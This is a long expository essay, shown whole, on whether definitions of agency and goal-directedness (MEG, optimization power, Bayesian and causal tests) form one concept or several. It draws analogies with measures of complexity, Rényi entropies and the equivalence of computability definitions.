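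Godfrey-Smith's settlement worked because each account answered a question biologists were already asking. The same settlement can reconcile the verdicts on the go network with and without its training. It can't resolve the disagreement between Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. about the network alone, because neither group is asking why the network exists. A similar settlement would need a different pair of questions, such as how to predict the network's moves in ordinary games and whether it would change its strategy if its moves had different effects.

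## Complexity: a concept with dozens of measures

Biology has two main accounts of function, but the study of complexity has dozens of measures. In 1986 or 1987 the physicist Heinz Pagels suggested to a doctoral student, Seth Lloyd, that they find a mathematical measure of complexity, so that Lloyd could point a device at anything, like Spock in *Star Trek*, and read off a number. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, Lloyd recalls that he spent a month in a library looking up measures and found that almost every field had its own set that worked well there.

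Lloyd's "Measures of Complexity: A Nonexhaustive List" (2001) groups the measures by whether they concern how hard something is to describe, how hard it is to create, or how organized it is. *Emergence* (2025), a review of how simple rules lead to complex behaviour, reports the same grouping from later work. It also describes a 1999 issue of the journal *Science* on complex systems, in which each article associated complexity with different properties.

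### Four measures

Kolmogorov complexity belongs to the description group. For a string *x* of 0s and 1s, the Kolmogorov complexity *K(x)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how hard a string is to create. It is based on how long a short program takes to run:

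*Depth(x)* = fewest steps needed by any program that outputs *x* and is at most *z* bits longer than the shortest one

The allowance *z* is there because a program a few bits longer than the shortest may run much faster. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) compares Kolmogorov complexity to the size of a compressed file and logical depth to the time needed to decompress the file.

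Effective complexity measures organization. Gell-Mann and Lloyd, who proposed it, describe it as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, make this precise by treating a theory of *x* as a probability distribution *E* over strings. A good theory meets two conditions:

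- The string is typical of the theory, which means that *E(x)* isn't much less than 2^−*H(E)*, where *H(E)* is the entropy of *E*, or how much it leaves to chance.
- The total *K(E)* + *H(E)* is at most *K(x)* + Δ, where Δ is a small allowance.

The effective complexity of *x* is the smallest *K(E)* of any good theory.

Statistical complexity, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced, also measures organization, but it applies to a process that produces symbols one after another. We group together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for what comes next, and call each group a state. If the process is in state *s* with probability *P(s)*, then

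*C* = −(sum of *P(s)* × log₂ *P(s)* over all states)

This is the least memory, in bits, that someone needs to predict the process as well as possible.

### A repeated pattern, a random string and pi

The table applies these measures to three strings, each a million bits long. It leaves out constants that depend on the programming language.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity | Statistical complexity |
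|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | About 20 bits | About a million steps | At most about 20 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | About a million steps | At most about 20 bits | 0 |
| Pi in binary | A short program plus about 20 bits | Many more steps | At most about the same as its Kolmogorov complexity | 0, if we don't recognize it |

Each string scores highest on one measure. The coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Most strings are like this because there are fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. A short program can print either of the other two strings given its length, 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write in binary.

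Pi is the deepest because a program has to calculate it but can print the coin tosses straight from a list. Lloyd mentions the ancient method of approximating pi with polygons drawn inside and outside a circle, which would take a very long time to give a million bits. Modern formulas are much faster, so pi's depth falls once *z* is large enough to allow programs that use them.

The repeated 01 has the highest statistical complexity, because predicting the next symbol requires remembering the last one. The process has two equally likely states, which gives 1 bit. With coin tosses the past makes no difference, so there is only one state, which gives zero bits. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) notes that mathematicians believe the digits of pi are spread as evenly as random ones. Someone who looked only at their statistics would therefore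 treat them as coin tosses, even though recognizing pi would make every digit predictable.

None of the strings has high effective complexity. For the coin tosses, one theory gives this exact string a probability of 1, so it takes a million bits to state and leaves no bits to chance. Another theory makes all strings of that length equally likely, so it takes about 20 bits to state and leaves a million bits to chance. Both totals are close to a million bits, so we take the theory that is shorter to state. That theory isn't good enough for the repeated 01, because its total is far more than the 20 or so bits needed to describe that string.

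Ay and colleagues prove that for every length there is a string with an effective complexity close to that length, so effective complexity isn't low for everything. No short program can print such a string, because effective complexity can't exceed Kolmogorov complexity by more than Δ.

### Order, randomness and what lies between

People who propose these measures often want complexity to be low for both perfect order and perfect randomness. A salt crystal and the air in a room should score low, and a bacterium high. Crutchfield wrote that statistical complexity works this way, but Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, object that it rises steadily with order. A sequence that repeats every 1,024 symbols is perfectly ordered, yet it has 1,024 equally likely states and scores 10 bits. Randomness can also lower the score. If a 0 always follows a 1, but a coin toss decides what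 follows a 0, the two states have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the process scores 0.92 bits, less than the 1 bit for strict alternation of 0 and 1.

This shows that an ordered string can score high, but the score doesn't always rise with order. A string of only 1s is perfectly ordered and scores 0. Statistical complexity measures how much of the past matters for prediction, which is related to order but not identical to it.

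### Who picks the regularities

The philosopher James McAllister criticized effective complexity because a thing doesn't have a unique set of relevant regularities, so its effective complexity has no unique value. Ay and colleagues support this with an example. Physicists have measured the fine-structure constant at about 1/137. A scientist who thinks this value needs explaining will accept only theories that predict it, while another may dismiss it as an accident. The first scientist will tend to find a higher effective complexity for the same universe, because requiring a theory to explain more can't make the shortest acceptable theory any shorter.

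Ay and colleagues deal with this by making the requirements part of the formula, so anyone who states the same requirements and allowances gets the same value. Céspedes and Fuentes (2020), in *Effective Complexity*, also accept that the value isn't unique, but think a well-defined context could determine it. This seems to be the right reply to McAllister's objection, though it means giving up on a measure that works without such specifications. MEG similarly depends on the choice of target variables.

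The allowance Δ also matters. If we raised it to a million bits for the repeated 01, the theory that all strings are equally likely would become acceptable, and the string's pattern would no longer count as a regularity.

### A theorem that links two measures

Ay and colleagues found an unexpected connection between effective complexity and logical depth. If a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, its logical depth must be astronomically large. The threshold is roughly the number of bits it takes to state the length of the string's shortest program, which is only about 20 for a typical string of a million bits, plus some constants. The proof works by showing that a string with a fast short program has low effective complexity:

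1. Choose a simple function *f* that grows extremely fast, such as a tower of powers for which *f*(3) is already 7.6 trillion. Suppose that a nearly shortest program for *x* has *y* bits and finishes within *f(y)* steps.
2. Collect all the strings that programs of at most *y* bits can print within *f(y)* steps. There are fewer than 2^(*y* + 1) of them, and specifying the whole collection requires only *y* and *f*.
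3. The theory that every string in this collection is equally likely counts as a good theory of *x*, because its total is close to the minimum.
4. The effective complexity of *x* is therefore no more than the few bits needed to state *y* and *f*. Any string with a higher effective complexity must take longer than *f(y)* steps.

The theorem applies to strings that meet a technical condition, and most do. It doesn't require any particular depth below the threshold. Random strings fall just below the threshold and are as shallow as strings can be.

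The theorem connects a measure of organization with a measure of how hard things are to create, even though Lloyd's list puts them in separate groups. Two measures in the same group can be less closely related. Lloyd and Pagels introduced thermodynamic depth, which is based on what it took to put a system together, as a physical counterpart of logical depth. Lloyd thinks the two are essentially the same where they overlap. But *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) classes thermodynamic depth as based on entropy rather than computation. It studies a version of depth for parallel computers that is close to Bennett's logical depth but not to thermodynamic depth.

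Thermodynamic depth also resembles an etiological account of function. Lloyd is unsure what the logical depth of a bacterium's metabolism would be, but is confident that its thermodynamic depth is huge, because it took billions of years to evolve. The formula averages −*k* × ln *P*(history) over the histories that could have led to the system's present state, where *k* is a physical constant. Wiesner and Ladyman point out that it gives no method for finding those histories or assigning their probabilities. They add that the rate at which the measure grows with longer histories is an entropy rate, so it measures disorder, although it was meant to capture history.

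### Features instead of a number

In *What is a Complex System?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2013) argued that statistical complexity best captures the order that complex systems produce. They also proposed conditions for being a complex system, but allowed that a system might meet them all without being complex. Wiesner and Ladyman later concluded that no single number can capture complexity, because it is a collection of features. Each measure quantifies one or more of these features rather than complexity as such.

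They still think that "complex system" has a definition. A complex system must have all of the following:

- many elements
- many interactions between them
- disorder
- feedback
- openness to its surroundings, which keeps it out of equilibrium

A complex system must also show at least one result of these conditions, such as self-organization, structure at several scales, memory or adaptive behaviour. This definition separates a system from what it produces. A beehive is complex, but its honeycomb is a static, ordered structure that the hive made. The verdicts on the thermostat, with and without its designers, need a similar distinction.

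Wiesner and Ladyman count the universe as a complex system under this definition, and a candle flame probably qualifies too. The flame has many interacting molecules, a flow of energy, and heat that melts the wax that feeds it. On this view, "complex" still refers to something, but to a very broad class of systems rather than a quantity that systems have in different amounts.

### The measures people kept

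The many measures haven't stopped research on complex systems, because most researchers need to quantify only a particular feature. Ecologists, for example, measure diversity with Shannon entropy, *H*, and convert it into 2^*H*, the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. A wood with two species in proportions of 90% and 10% scores about 1.4. Researchers have computed statistical complexity for protein shapes, atmospheric turbulence and cellular automata.

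Kolmogorov complexity became a basic tool of mathematics and computer science, although it is uncomputable. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* says it really measures randomness. For strings from a known random source, its average equals the source's Shannon entropy up to a constant. Wiesner and Ladyman regard logical depth and effective complexity as something like thought experiments that influenced how people think about complexity but aren't practical tools. In *Complexity Measure Discussion*, Feldman (2006) notes that measures based on universal computers can't distinguish systems that a simpler kind of machine could describe from those that need a more powerful one, because a universal computer can imitate any other.

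Bennett continued to defend depth in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). He argues that entropy-based measures are generally unsatisfactory for the kind of complexity found in nature, and that the amount of computation needed to produce an object captures it better.

Comparison between fields has suffered more. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) seeks a measure that could settle whether a desert is more complex than a tundra, or a parasite more complex than its host. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) looks for one scale that runs from materials that merely respond to a stimulus to those that could count as intelligent. Such a scale would need the same units and the same zero point for every class of material. One candidate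 separates soft materials from organisms, but it relies on counting "functional elements", and people can disagree about what those are.

New measures are still appearing. *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet* (2026) rejects effective complexity, thermodynamic depth and statistical complexity for arbitrary data, because each requires assumptions about the data's source or history. It uses image compression instead. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) arranges the existing measures along three axes to clarify what each is for, without trying to choose the best one.

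### How far the comparison with goals holds

Wiesner and Ladyman's list of features resembles the eight dimensions of agency in *Agency from a Causal Perspective*. On both lists, a system can score high on one feature and low on another, so we have no reason to expect a single ranking.

The complexity measures coexist partly because their users stopped arguing over which one defines the word. Few people who use Kolmogorov complexity believe that a million coin tosses are complex in the ordinary sense, so the tosses can score high on that measure and low on logical depth without contradiction. Orseau et al. and Kenton et al., however, both want to define "agent". They could end their dispute over the frozen go network by dropping the word and reporting separately how well a goal predicts the network's moves and whether its policy adapts.

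Replacing one word with several measures would be harder for goal-directedness than it was for complexity. An ecologist can measure diversity without deciding how complex a forest is. But the argument that AI systems with goals are dangerous uses "goal-directed" in its premises, so anyone who replaced the word would have to work out which measures the argument depends on.

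## Entropy: many measures connected by theorems

The theorem of Ay and colleagues connects two measures of complexity that had seemed unrelated. Entropy also has many versions, but theorems connecting them are common.

### Four numbers for one distribution

Suppose a source sends one of four symbols, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its Shannon entropy is the average number of bits that a symbol carries:

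*H* = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all outcomes)

The four symbols carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the average is 1.75. Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961), introduced a whole family of entropies, one for each order *α*:

*H_α* = (1 / (1 − *α*)) × log₂(sum of *p*^*α* over all outcomes)

The formula is undefined at *α* = 1, but *H_α* approaches Shannon entropy as *α* approaches 1, so Shannon entropy counts as the entropy of order 1. Higher orders give more weight to the most likely outcomes. Each of the four best-known orders measures a different property of the source.

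| Order | Entropy | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 bits | Counting: labels of equal length for four symbols need 2 bits |
| 1 | 1.75 bits | Coding: the best code uses 1.75 bits per symbol on average |
| 2 | 1.54 bits | Collisions: two independent symbols match with probability 11/32, which is 2^−1.54 |
| Infinite | 1 bit | Guessing: the best single guess is right with probability 1/2, which is 2^−1 |

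Using entropy of the wrong order can be a serious mistake. Suppose half of all users choose the same popular password, and the rest choose at random from 2^100 others. The Shannon entropy is 51 bits, which sounds secure, but an attacker who tries the popular password first succeeds half the time. The entropy of infinite order, which is 1 bit, is the right measure here.

### What the theorems say

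Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), asked for a measure of uncertainty that meets three conditions:

1. It changes continuously with the probabilities.
2. If all outcomes are equally likely, it rises with their number.
3. Splitting a choice into two stages leaves the total unchanged, provided we weight the second stage by the probability of reaching it.

Shannon proved that only *H* meets all three, up to the choice of unit. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 illustrate the third condition. We can choose among the three outcomes in one stage, or we can first toss a coin between the first outcome and the other two, then choose between those two with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Shannon entropy is 1.46 bits either way, but the entropy of order 2 is 1.36 bits in one stage and 1.42 in two.

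Rényi noticed that the whole family, at every order, satisfies a weaker condition, which requires only that the entropy of two independent experiments be the sum of their separate entropies. Mixtures of different orders satisfy it too. A similar theorem covers the Rényi divergences, which extend Kullback–Leibler divergence in the same way. According to *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019), a measure of difference between two distributions must be built from Rényi divergences if it adds up over independent observations, never grows when someone processes the data, and stays finite in well-behaved cases.

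The Rényi entropies form a single curve that never rises as the order increases. Each entropy is −log₂ of an average of the probabilities, with each probability weighted by itself, and this average never falls as the order increases. Order 0 uses the harmonic mean, order 1 the geometric mean, order 2 the arithmetic mean and infinite order the maximum. For the four symbols, these averages are 0.25, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.5. If all outcomes are equally likely, the averages are the same and the curve is flat.

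Other families often measure the same thing on a different scale. The Tsallis entropy of order 2 is the probability that two independently drawn symbols differ, which is 21/32 here. It isn't additive over independent experiments, but *On entropy, entropy-like quantities, and applications* (2022) notes that at any fixed order, Tsallis and Rényi entropies rise and fall together. They therefore rank all distributions the same way.

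Kolmogorov complexity looks quite different from entropy, since it applies to a single string and not to a distribution. But for any distribution *P* that a program can compute, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives

*H(P)* ≤ average of *K(x)* under *P* ≤ *H(P)* + *K(P)* + a constant

where *K(P)* is the length of the shortest program that computes *P*. The lower limit holds because the shortest programs are themselves a code, and no code does better than *H(P)* on average. (This requires a programming language in which the computer can tell where each program ends.) The upper limit holds because one way to print *x* is to describe *P* and then give the codeword for *x* in the best code for *P*. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, *H(P)* is 469 bits, and describing the coin adds little.

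The code that is best for one distribution can be terrible for another. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls it remarkable that a single code, made up of the shortest programs, is nearly the best for every computable distribution. The gap between this code and the best one can still be large if the distribution is itself complex. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a distribution that always produces the same complex string. The distribution's entropy is 0, but the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at least the string's length.

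The variational principle connects two entropies of systems that change step by step. Topological entropy is the rate at which the number of distinguishable histories grows, and it doesn't involve probabilities. Measure entropy, also called Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, is the average new information per step when the histories are assigned probabilities that stay the same over time. For example, there are 2 sequences of 0s and 1s of length one with no two 1s in a row, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four. The number grows by a factor that approaches 1.618, so the topological entropy is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694 bits per step.

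If a coin toss decides what follows each 0, the measure entropy is 0.667 bits per step, because two steps in three involve a toss. If another 0 follows with probability 0.618 instead, the measure entropy rises to 0.694. The variational principle states that the topological entropy is the least upper bound of the measure entropies. *Co-compact entropy and its variational principle for non-compact spaces* (2013) recounts that Goodwyn proved measure entropy can't exceed topological entropy, and that Dinaburg and then Goodman proved the bound is exact for systems on compact spaces. *Survey on entropy-type invariants of sub-exponential growth in dynamical systems* (2020) describes topological entropy as measuring a system's maximal complexity and measure entropy as measuring its statistical complexity.

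### Why few people mind, and what physicists still dispute

Every Rényi entropy is a function of the same probabilities, so anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate all of them. One person can report 1.75 bits for the four symbols and another 1.54 without disagreeing, because they are reporting different entropies of the same distribution.

Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, applies the same family to ecology. In one example, a community of birds has four species but most of the birds belong to one of them, while another community has three equally common species. Low orders rate the first as more diverse because it has more species, and high orders rate the second as more diverse because they give more weight to common species. Leinster holds that neither viewpoint is wrong and that scientists choose an order to suit their purpose. He also proves that this family contains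 the only measures of diversity with certain natural properties, so choosing among measures with those properties only requires choosing an order.

These measures needed useful implications as well as axioms to win acceptance. Shannon described the uniqueness theorem as unnecessary to the theory and wrote, "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." The main implications were about communication. For example, the source above can produce 2^2000 different messages of 1,000 symbols, but about 2^1750 of them have nearly all the probability, so an engineer can plan for 1,750 bits. *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (Aczél, 1984) accordingly sorts the later generalizations into promising and less promising ones.

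Entropy is still controversial in thermodynamics, where it began. Rudolf Clausius defined it in 1865 using heat divided by absolute temperature. If 1,200 joules flow from a large body at 400 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin, the first loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the second gains 4, so the total rises. The second law of thermodynamics is roughly that the total never falls. Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, writes that this law is "not very well understood at all", including how to formulate it. Specialists disagree, for example, about whether Clausius's relation between heat and entropy holds in every process or only in reversible ones. Thermodynamic entropy also describes systems in equilibrium, while the classical entropies in Landsman's lectures describe how unlikely fluctuations away from equilibrium are. These disputes are about physics, and both sides accept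 that the four symbols have a Shannon entropy of 1.75 bits.

### Deriving MEG from the least disturbance

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for a theory of optimization modelled on Shannon's theory of information. Shannon's conditions led to a new quantity, but the six conditions in *Optimisation Measures* led back to expected utility. MEG is nevertheless closely related to another existing measure, Garrabrant's measure of the least disturbance needed to do as well as a system does. The derivation below is new, though MacDermott co-wrote both the post and the paper on MEG.

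Suppose a system makes a single decision with *n* options, and option *a* has expected utility *u(a)*.

1. The most random policy with a given expected utility has the form *q(a)* = exp(*β* × *u(a)*) / *Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. So ln *q(a)* = *β* × *u(a)* − ln *Z*.
2. The average of ln *q(a)* under any policy therefore depends only on that policy's expected utility.
3. The policy of this form that best predicts the system, *q\**, has the same expected utility as the system. MacDermott and colleagues use this fact to find it. Averaging ln *q\*(a)* under the system's policy therefore gives the same result as averaging it under *q\** itself.
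4. MEG is then the average under *q\** of ln *q\*(a)* − ln(1/*n*), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D(q\*‖uniform)*.

If the system does as well as possible, *β* is infinite and the same argument works as a limit.

The divergence of a policy from the uniform one is ln *n* minus the policy's entropy. Since *q\** has the highest entropy of any policy with its expected utility, it also has the smallest divergence. MEG is therefore the smallest divergence from the uniform policy among policies that do as well as the system, provided the outcomes are the actions themselves and the system does better than chance.

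MEG is almost Garrabrant's measure, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Garrabrant's measure is a minimum of *D(default‖p′)*, while MEG is a minimum of *D(p′‖default)*. They are identical only if we reverse the order in one of them, as the table, in nats, shows.

| System | MEG | Garrabrant, reversed | Garrabrant, as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
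| Mouse that always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| System that always picks the middle of three options worth 0, 3 and 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

There are good reasons to prefer the reversed order. Guaranteeing the best outcome would no longer get an infinite score, and if all outcomes are equally likely by default, it would get the same score as under Yudkowsky's measure. The post already uses the reversed order for systems that do worse than the default, so a mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.19, while one that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.22. Using the reversed order for both would give the second mouse a score of 0.19.

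The condition that the outcomes are the actions matters because MEG measures how far the choices are from random, not how much they change the result. If Kenton and colleagues' mouse on ice always tries to go right, its MEG is 0.69 nats, because it always makes the better choice. But compared with choosing at random, this raises its chance of getting the cheese only from 50% to 70%, a disturbance of 0.08 nats.

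### Long runs of decisions

Cramér's theorem, a result in probability, connects both measures with optimization power. As Landsman presents it, the theorem describes how quickly the probability of an unusually high average falls as a series of random choices gets longer. Suppose *N* decisions are random and independent, and we rank the results by average utility. The probability of an average of at least *x* shrinks roughly like exp(−*N* × *D*), where *D* is the smallest divergence from uniform of any distribution with an average utility of *x*. By the derivation above, *D* is the MEG per decision of a system that achieves this average. Optimization power per decision therefore approaches MEG per decision as the run gets longer. This inference is also new. It explains why the two measures agreed about long runs of the 80% thermostat, and shows that they would also agree when there are more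 options and other utilities.

Part of the Bayesian test converges on the same number. If there are two options and one is always right, we can compare Orseau and colleagues' agent explanation with a coin toss as predictors of the decisions. The table gives the results, in bits per decision, for a system that is right exactly 80% of the time.

| Number of decisions | Optimization power | Agent explanation's lead over a coin toss | MEG |
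|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.278 |
| 1,000 | 0.283 | 0.273 | 0.278 |

We can't tell from this whether the test will classify the system as an agent. A device can also learn to be right 80% of the time, so the device explanation's lead over a coin toss also approaches 0.278 bits per decision. The classification depends on the difference between the two explanations' total scores, which becomes negligible when we divide it by the number of decisions.

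Unlike all the Rényi entropies, MEG also doesn't add up across independent events. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest that the next step is to find conditions for a series of decisions, such as Shannon's condition that the information in independent events should add up. Suppose a mouse has two separate chances to get cheese, and always chooses correctly the first time but guesses the second time. Measured separately, its decisions have MEG scores of 1 bit and 0. Measured together, with the number of pieces of cheese as the utility, they score only 0.38 bits. This is because MEG models the mouse as equally competent at both decisions, so its best prediction is that the mouse will be right 75% of the time in each. This is arguably a fair description of how well the mouse pursues cheese overall, but it makes the score depend on how we group the decisions.

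### The missing links

MacDermott and colleagues compare MEG with the Bayesian test and the causal definition but prove no theorem connecting it to either. None of the works that introduced the five definitions contains a theorem connecting Flint's attractor-based definition or the causal definition to any of the others.

Some theorems of this kind are impossible. Suppose one thermostat follows a fixed rule, while another would detect swapped wires and reverse its rule. With normal wiring they behave identically, so they get the same optimization power, the same MEG and the same result in the Bayesian test. Only the second is an agent under the causal definition, so the causal verdict can't be calculated from those three results. The same is true of Flint's definition, since a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley gets the same optimization power as one placed and glued there.

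The Rényi entropies don't have this problem because they are all computed from the same probabilities. A theorem connecting all five definitions would need a similar shared starting point, such as a full description of how a system behaves under every disturbance and intervention.

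## One unfinished concept, several concepts, or no sharp core

Logicians found a shared starting point of this kind in the 1930s, when they wanted to define which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel described "general recursive" functions, whose values follow from a set of equations. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that these very different definitions are equivalent:

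A function on the whole numbers is definable in the lambda calculus if and only if it is general recursive, and if and only if a Turing machine can compute it.

The proof shows how each system can simulate the others. For example, we can write a Turing machine's whole configuration at one step as a single number. Arithmetic turns that number into the one for the next step, so a set of equations can compute the machine's steps until it stops.

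### Waiting for a theorem

People who think goal-directedness is one unfinished concept hope for something similar. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes Shannon as its model. Information was a vague idea until Shannon measured it in bits, and optimization might be made precise in the same way. In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel are less sure. They suggest that utility functions might already be the "true name" of optimization, or that the true name might not involve utilities.

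Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, also treats the definition of agency as unfinished, but points out that people can take measurements in the meantime. One measure is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that AI systems complete about half the time. For software tasks, it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. This measure tracks what a system can do and does not require a definition of a goal.

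Levine also compares two traditions that describe agents in different terms. In economics, an agent maximizes expected utility. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probability to the observations it wants, and it acts to make its observations unsurprising by that standard. A creature whose *g* puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. We can translate between the two by setting

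*u* = sum of log *g(x)* over all the agent's observations *x*

The translation omits the value active inference places on the information an action is expected to bring. Suppose an agent on its last move can stay in a warm room or enter one that is equally likely to be warm or cold. If *g* gives warmth a probability of 0.6 and cold 0.4, staying produces 0.74 bits of surprise. Entering produces 1.03 bits on average but also brings 1 bit of information, so an active inference agent would enter, while a utility maximizer would stay.

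Researchers might still converge if they agree on what a definition has to do. A 2021 survey of writing on goals found five requirements that kept coming up:

1. Not every utility function should count as a goal.
2. The more goal-directed a system is, the more its goal should help to explain and predict its behaviour.
3. A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
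4. It should look further ahead.
5. It should pursue its goal more efficiently, though it needs only a minimal ability to achieve it.

None of the five definitions meets all of these requirements, because none requires a system to look far ahead. With MEG, a system's score for a distant goal can't exceed its score for the nearer goals that lead to it. Looking ahead matters mostly to alignment researchers, who worry about long-range plans, and Dennett's account doesn't require it. The frozen go network also meets only one of the second and third requirements. The goal of winning explains its moves very well, but the network doesn't adapt when its stones start landing in the wrong places. Two people could therefore accept the whole list and still disagree about whether the network is goal-directed.

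The history of computability includes an example of an unfinished definition. In the 1920s logicians were using a class of functions, now called primitive recursive, which includes addition, multiplication and powers. Wilhelm Ackermann found a function that grows faster than any of them but that anyone with enough time and paper could calculate, so the class was clearly too narrow. The go network hasn't exposed a similar flaw in either definition of agency, because Kenton and colleagues don't regard it as an obvious agent that their definition misses, and Orseau and colleagues don't regard it as an obvious non-agent.

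Equivalence wasn't the only reason people accepted the definition of computability. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal until he saw Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating. The person can take in only a few symbols at a glance, change only a few at a time, and have only a limited number of states of mind, so a machine can carry out the same steps. Nobody has given a comparable argument that any of the five definitions captures everything involved in pursuing a goal.

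### Several concepts under one name

Alex Altair holds that optimization and agency are separate, and that the distinction between them is a natural one. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader pointed out that gradient descent seems to be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Altair agreed that it might be, and said that he and the reader were defining "agent" differently. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* describes maximizing a utility function as one kind of optimization, with additional structure. Flint's tiers are related in a similar way, and he advised talking about optimizing systems instead of optimizers to keep people from arguing over which part is the optimizer.

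A more general argument also favours several concepts. Suppose a friend drives us to the airport. We can ask whether we arrived, whether wanting to get there best explains the turns our friend took, and whether our friend would have taken another route if a bridge had been closed. A driver who knows only one route may pass the first two tests and fail the third, while a resourceful driver who gets stuck in traffic fails only the first. Outcomes, behaviour and responses to change are all worth knowing about, and we can't infer one from another.

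Psychologists have long made a distinction much like the one that divides opinion on the go network. In experiments from the early 1980s, they trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less, but heavily trained rats kept pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. By that standard, the go network's play is habitual, though extremely good. The experiments changed how much the rats wanted the outcome, whereas Kenton and colleagues mostly change what an action leads to. Psychologists also test how animals respond to that kind of change.

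*A Matter of Time* criticizes the "proliferation of diverse partial accounts" of agency and responds by separating four properties of living things: goal-directedness, agency, autonomy and open-endedness. An autonomous system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, and an open-ended system changes the norms and possibilities that define its own future. The paper orders the four properties by removing relationships from a model of a living system and checking what remains. This gives only a partial order, so some systems can't be ranked against each other.

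### Verdicts that change with the frame

The third reading starts from the choices people must make before they can apply any definition. Abel and colleagues call those choices arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard add that ordinary ideas about goals are indefinite. They ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts as wanting cheese, and whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants it with olives but not on its own. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain activity in mice tracked progress through a task. If animals can reach goals without representing them, we may not be able to identify an animal's goal by looking inside it.

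McGregor and colleagues treat the intentional stance as an optional way of looking at a system. They consider it a strength that their approach usually allows several acceptable interpretations of the same system.

A property can be precise even if it depends on choices and comes in degrees. Chocolate is much more poisonous to dogs than to people, and a small enough amount is harmless to both. Toxicologists still treat toxicity as real. They state the species and the dose, and other laboratories can check the result. A goal-directedness score stated with its variables and environment is relative in the same way. Showing that there is no core would require showing that no frame is better than any other, and Abel and colleagues leave that question open.

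Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would stop agency from being an objective feature of a system. They sort systems into three classes and hold that only Class III systems can be agents. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs, Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity.

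But their treatment of thermostats shows how hard it is to avoid choosing a frame. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though engineers use both names for a controller that switches something fully on or off. They also say that in Class I one can recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but knowing that a heater is on doesn't tell us whether the room is at 5°C or 15°C. So a thermostat's class seems to depend on how somebody models it.

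### What the three readings predict

How the definitions relate to one another is better evidence of which reading is right than how many there are, because the three readings predict different relationships. The number can't settle the question. Logicians have many definitions of computability, and they are all equivalent. Philosophers argued for decades over two accounts of biological function, while the infinitely many Rényi entropies cause almost no trouble. Anyone can also create a new definition by changing a threshold.

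| Question | One unfinished concept | Several concepts | No sharp core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conflicts vanish when everyone judges the same object on the same evidence? | Not always, but people can tell which definition is wrong | Yes, or they turn out to be about different questions | No, because verdicts still depend on arbitrary choices |
| Do theorems link the definitions? | Yes, and eventually show that they are equivalent | Within groups, but not across all of them | Only inside a particular frame |
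| Does each definition have its own use? | No, the best one replaces the rest | Yes | Few uses survive a change of frame |
| Do new definitions converge? | On one | On a few | On none |

Most of the conflicts over the thermostat and the ball disappeared, which supports the view that there are several concepts. The conflict over the go network remains, but it also supports this view. Everyone agrees that the network wins on ordinary boards and loses on mirrored ones, whichever frame we choose. The disagreement is only about whether to call something that behaves this way an agent.

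The theorems also fall into groups. Optimization power, MEG and the reversed form of Garrabrant's measure are in one group, but no theorem can derive the causal verdict from their scores.

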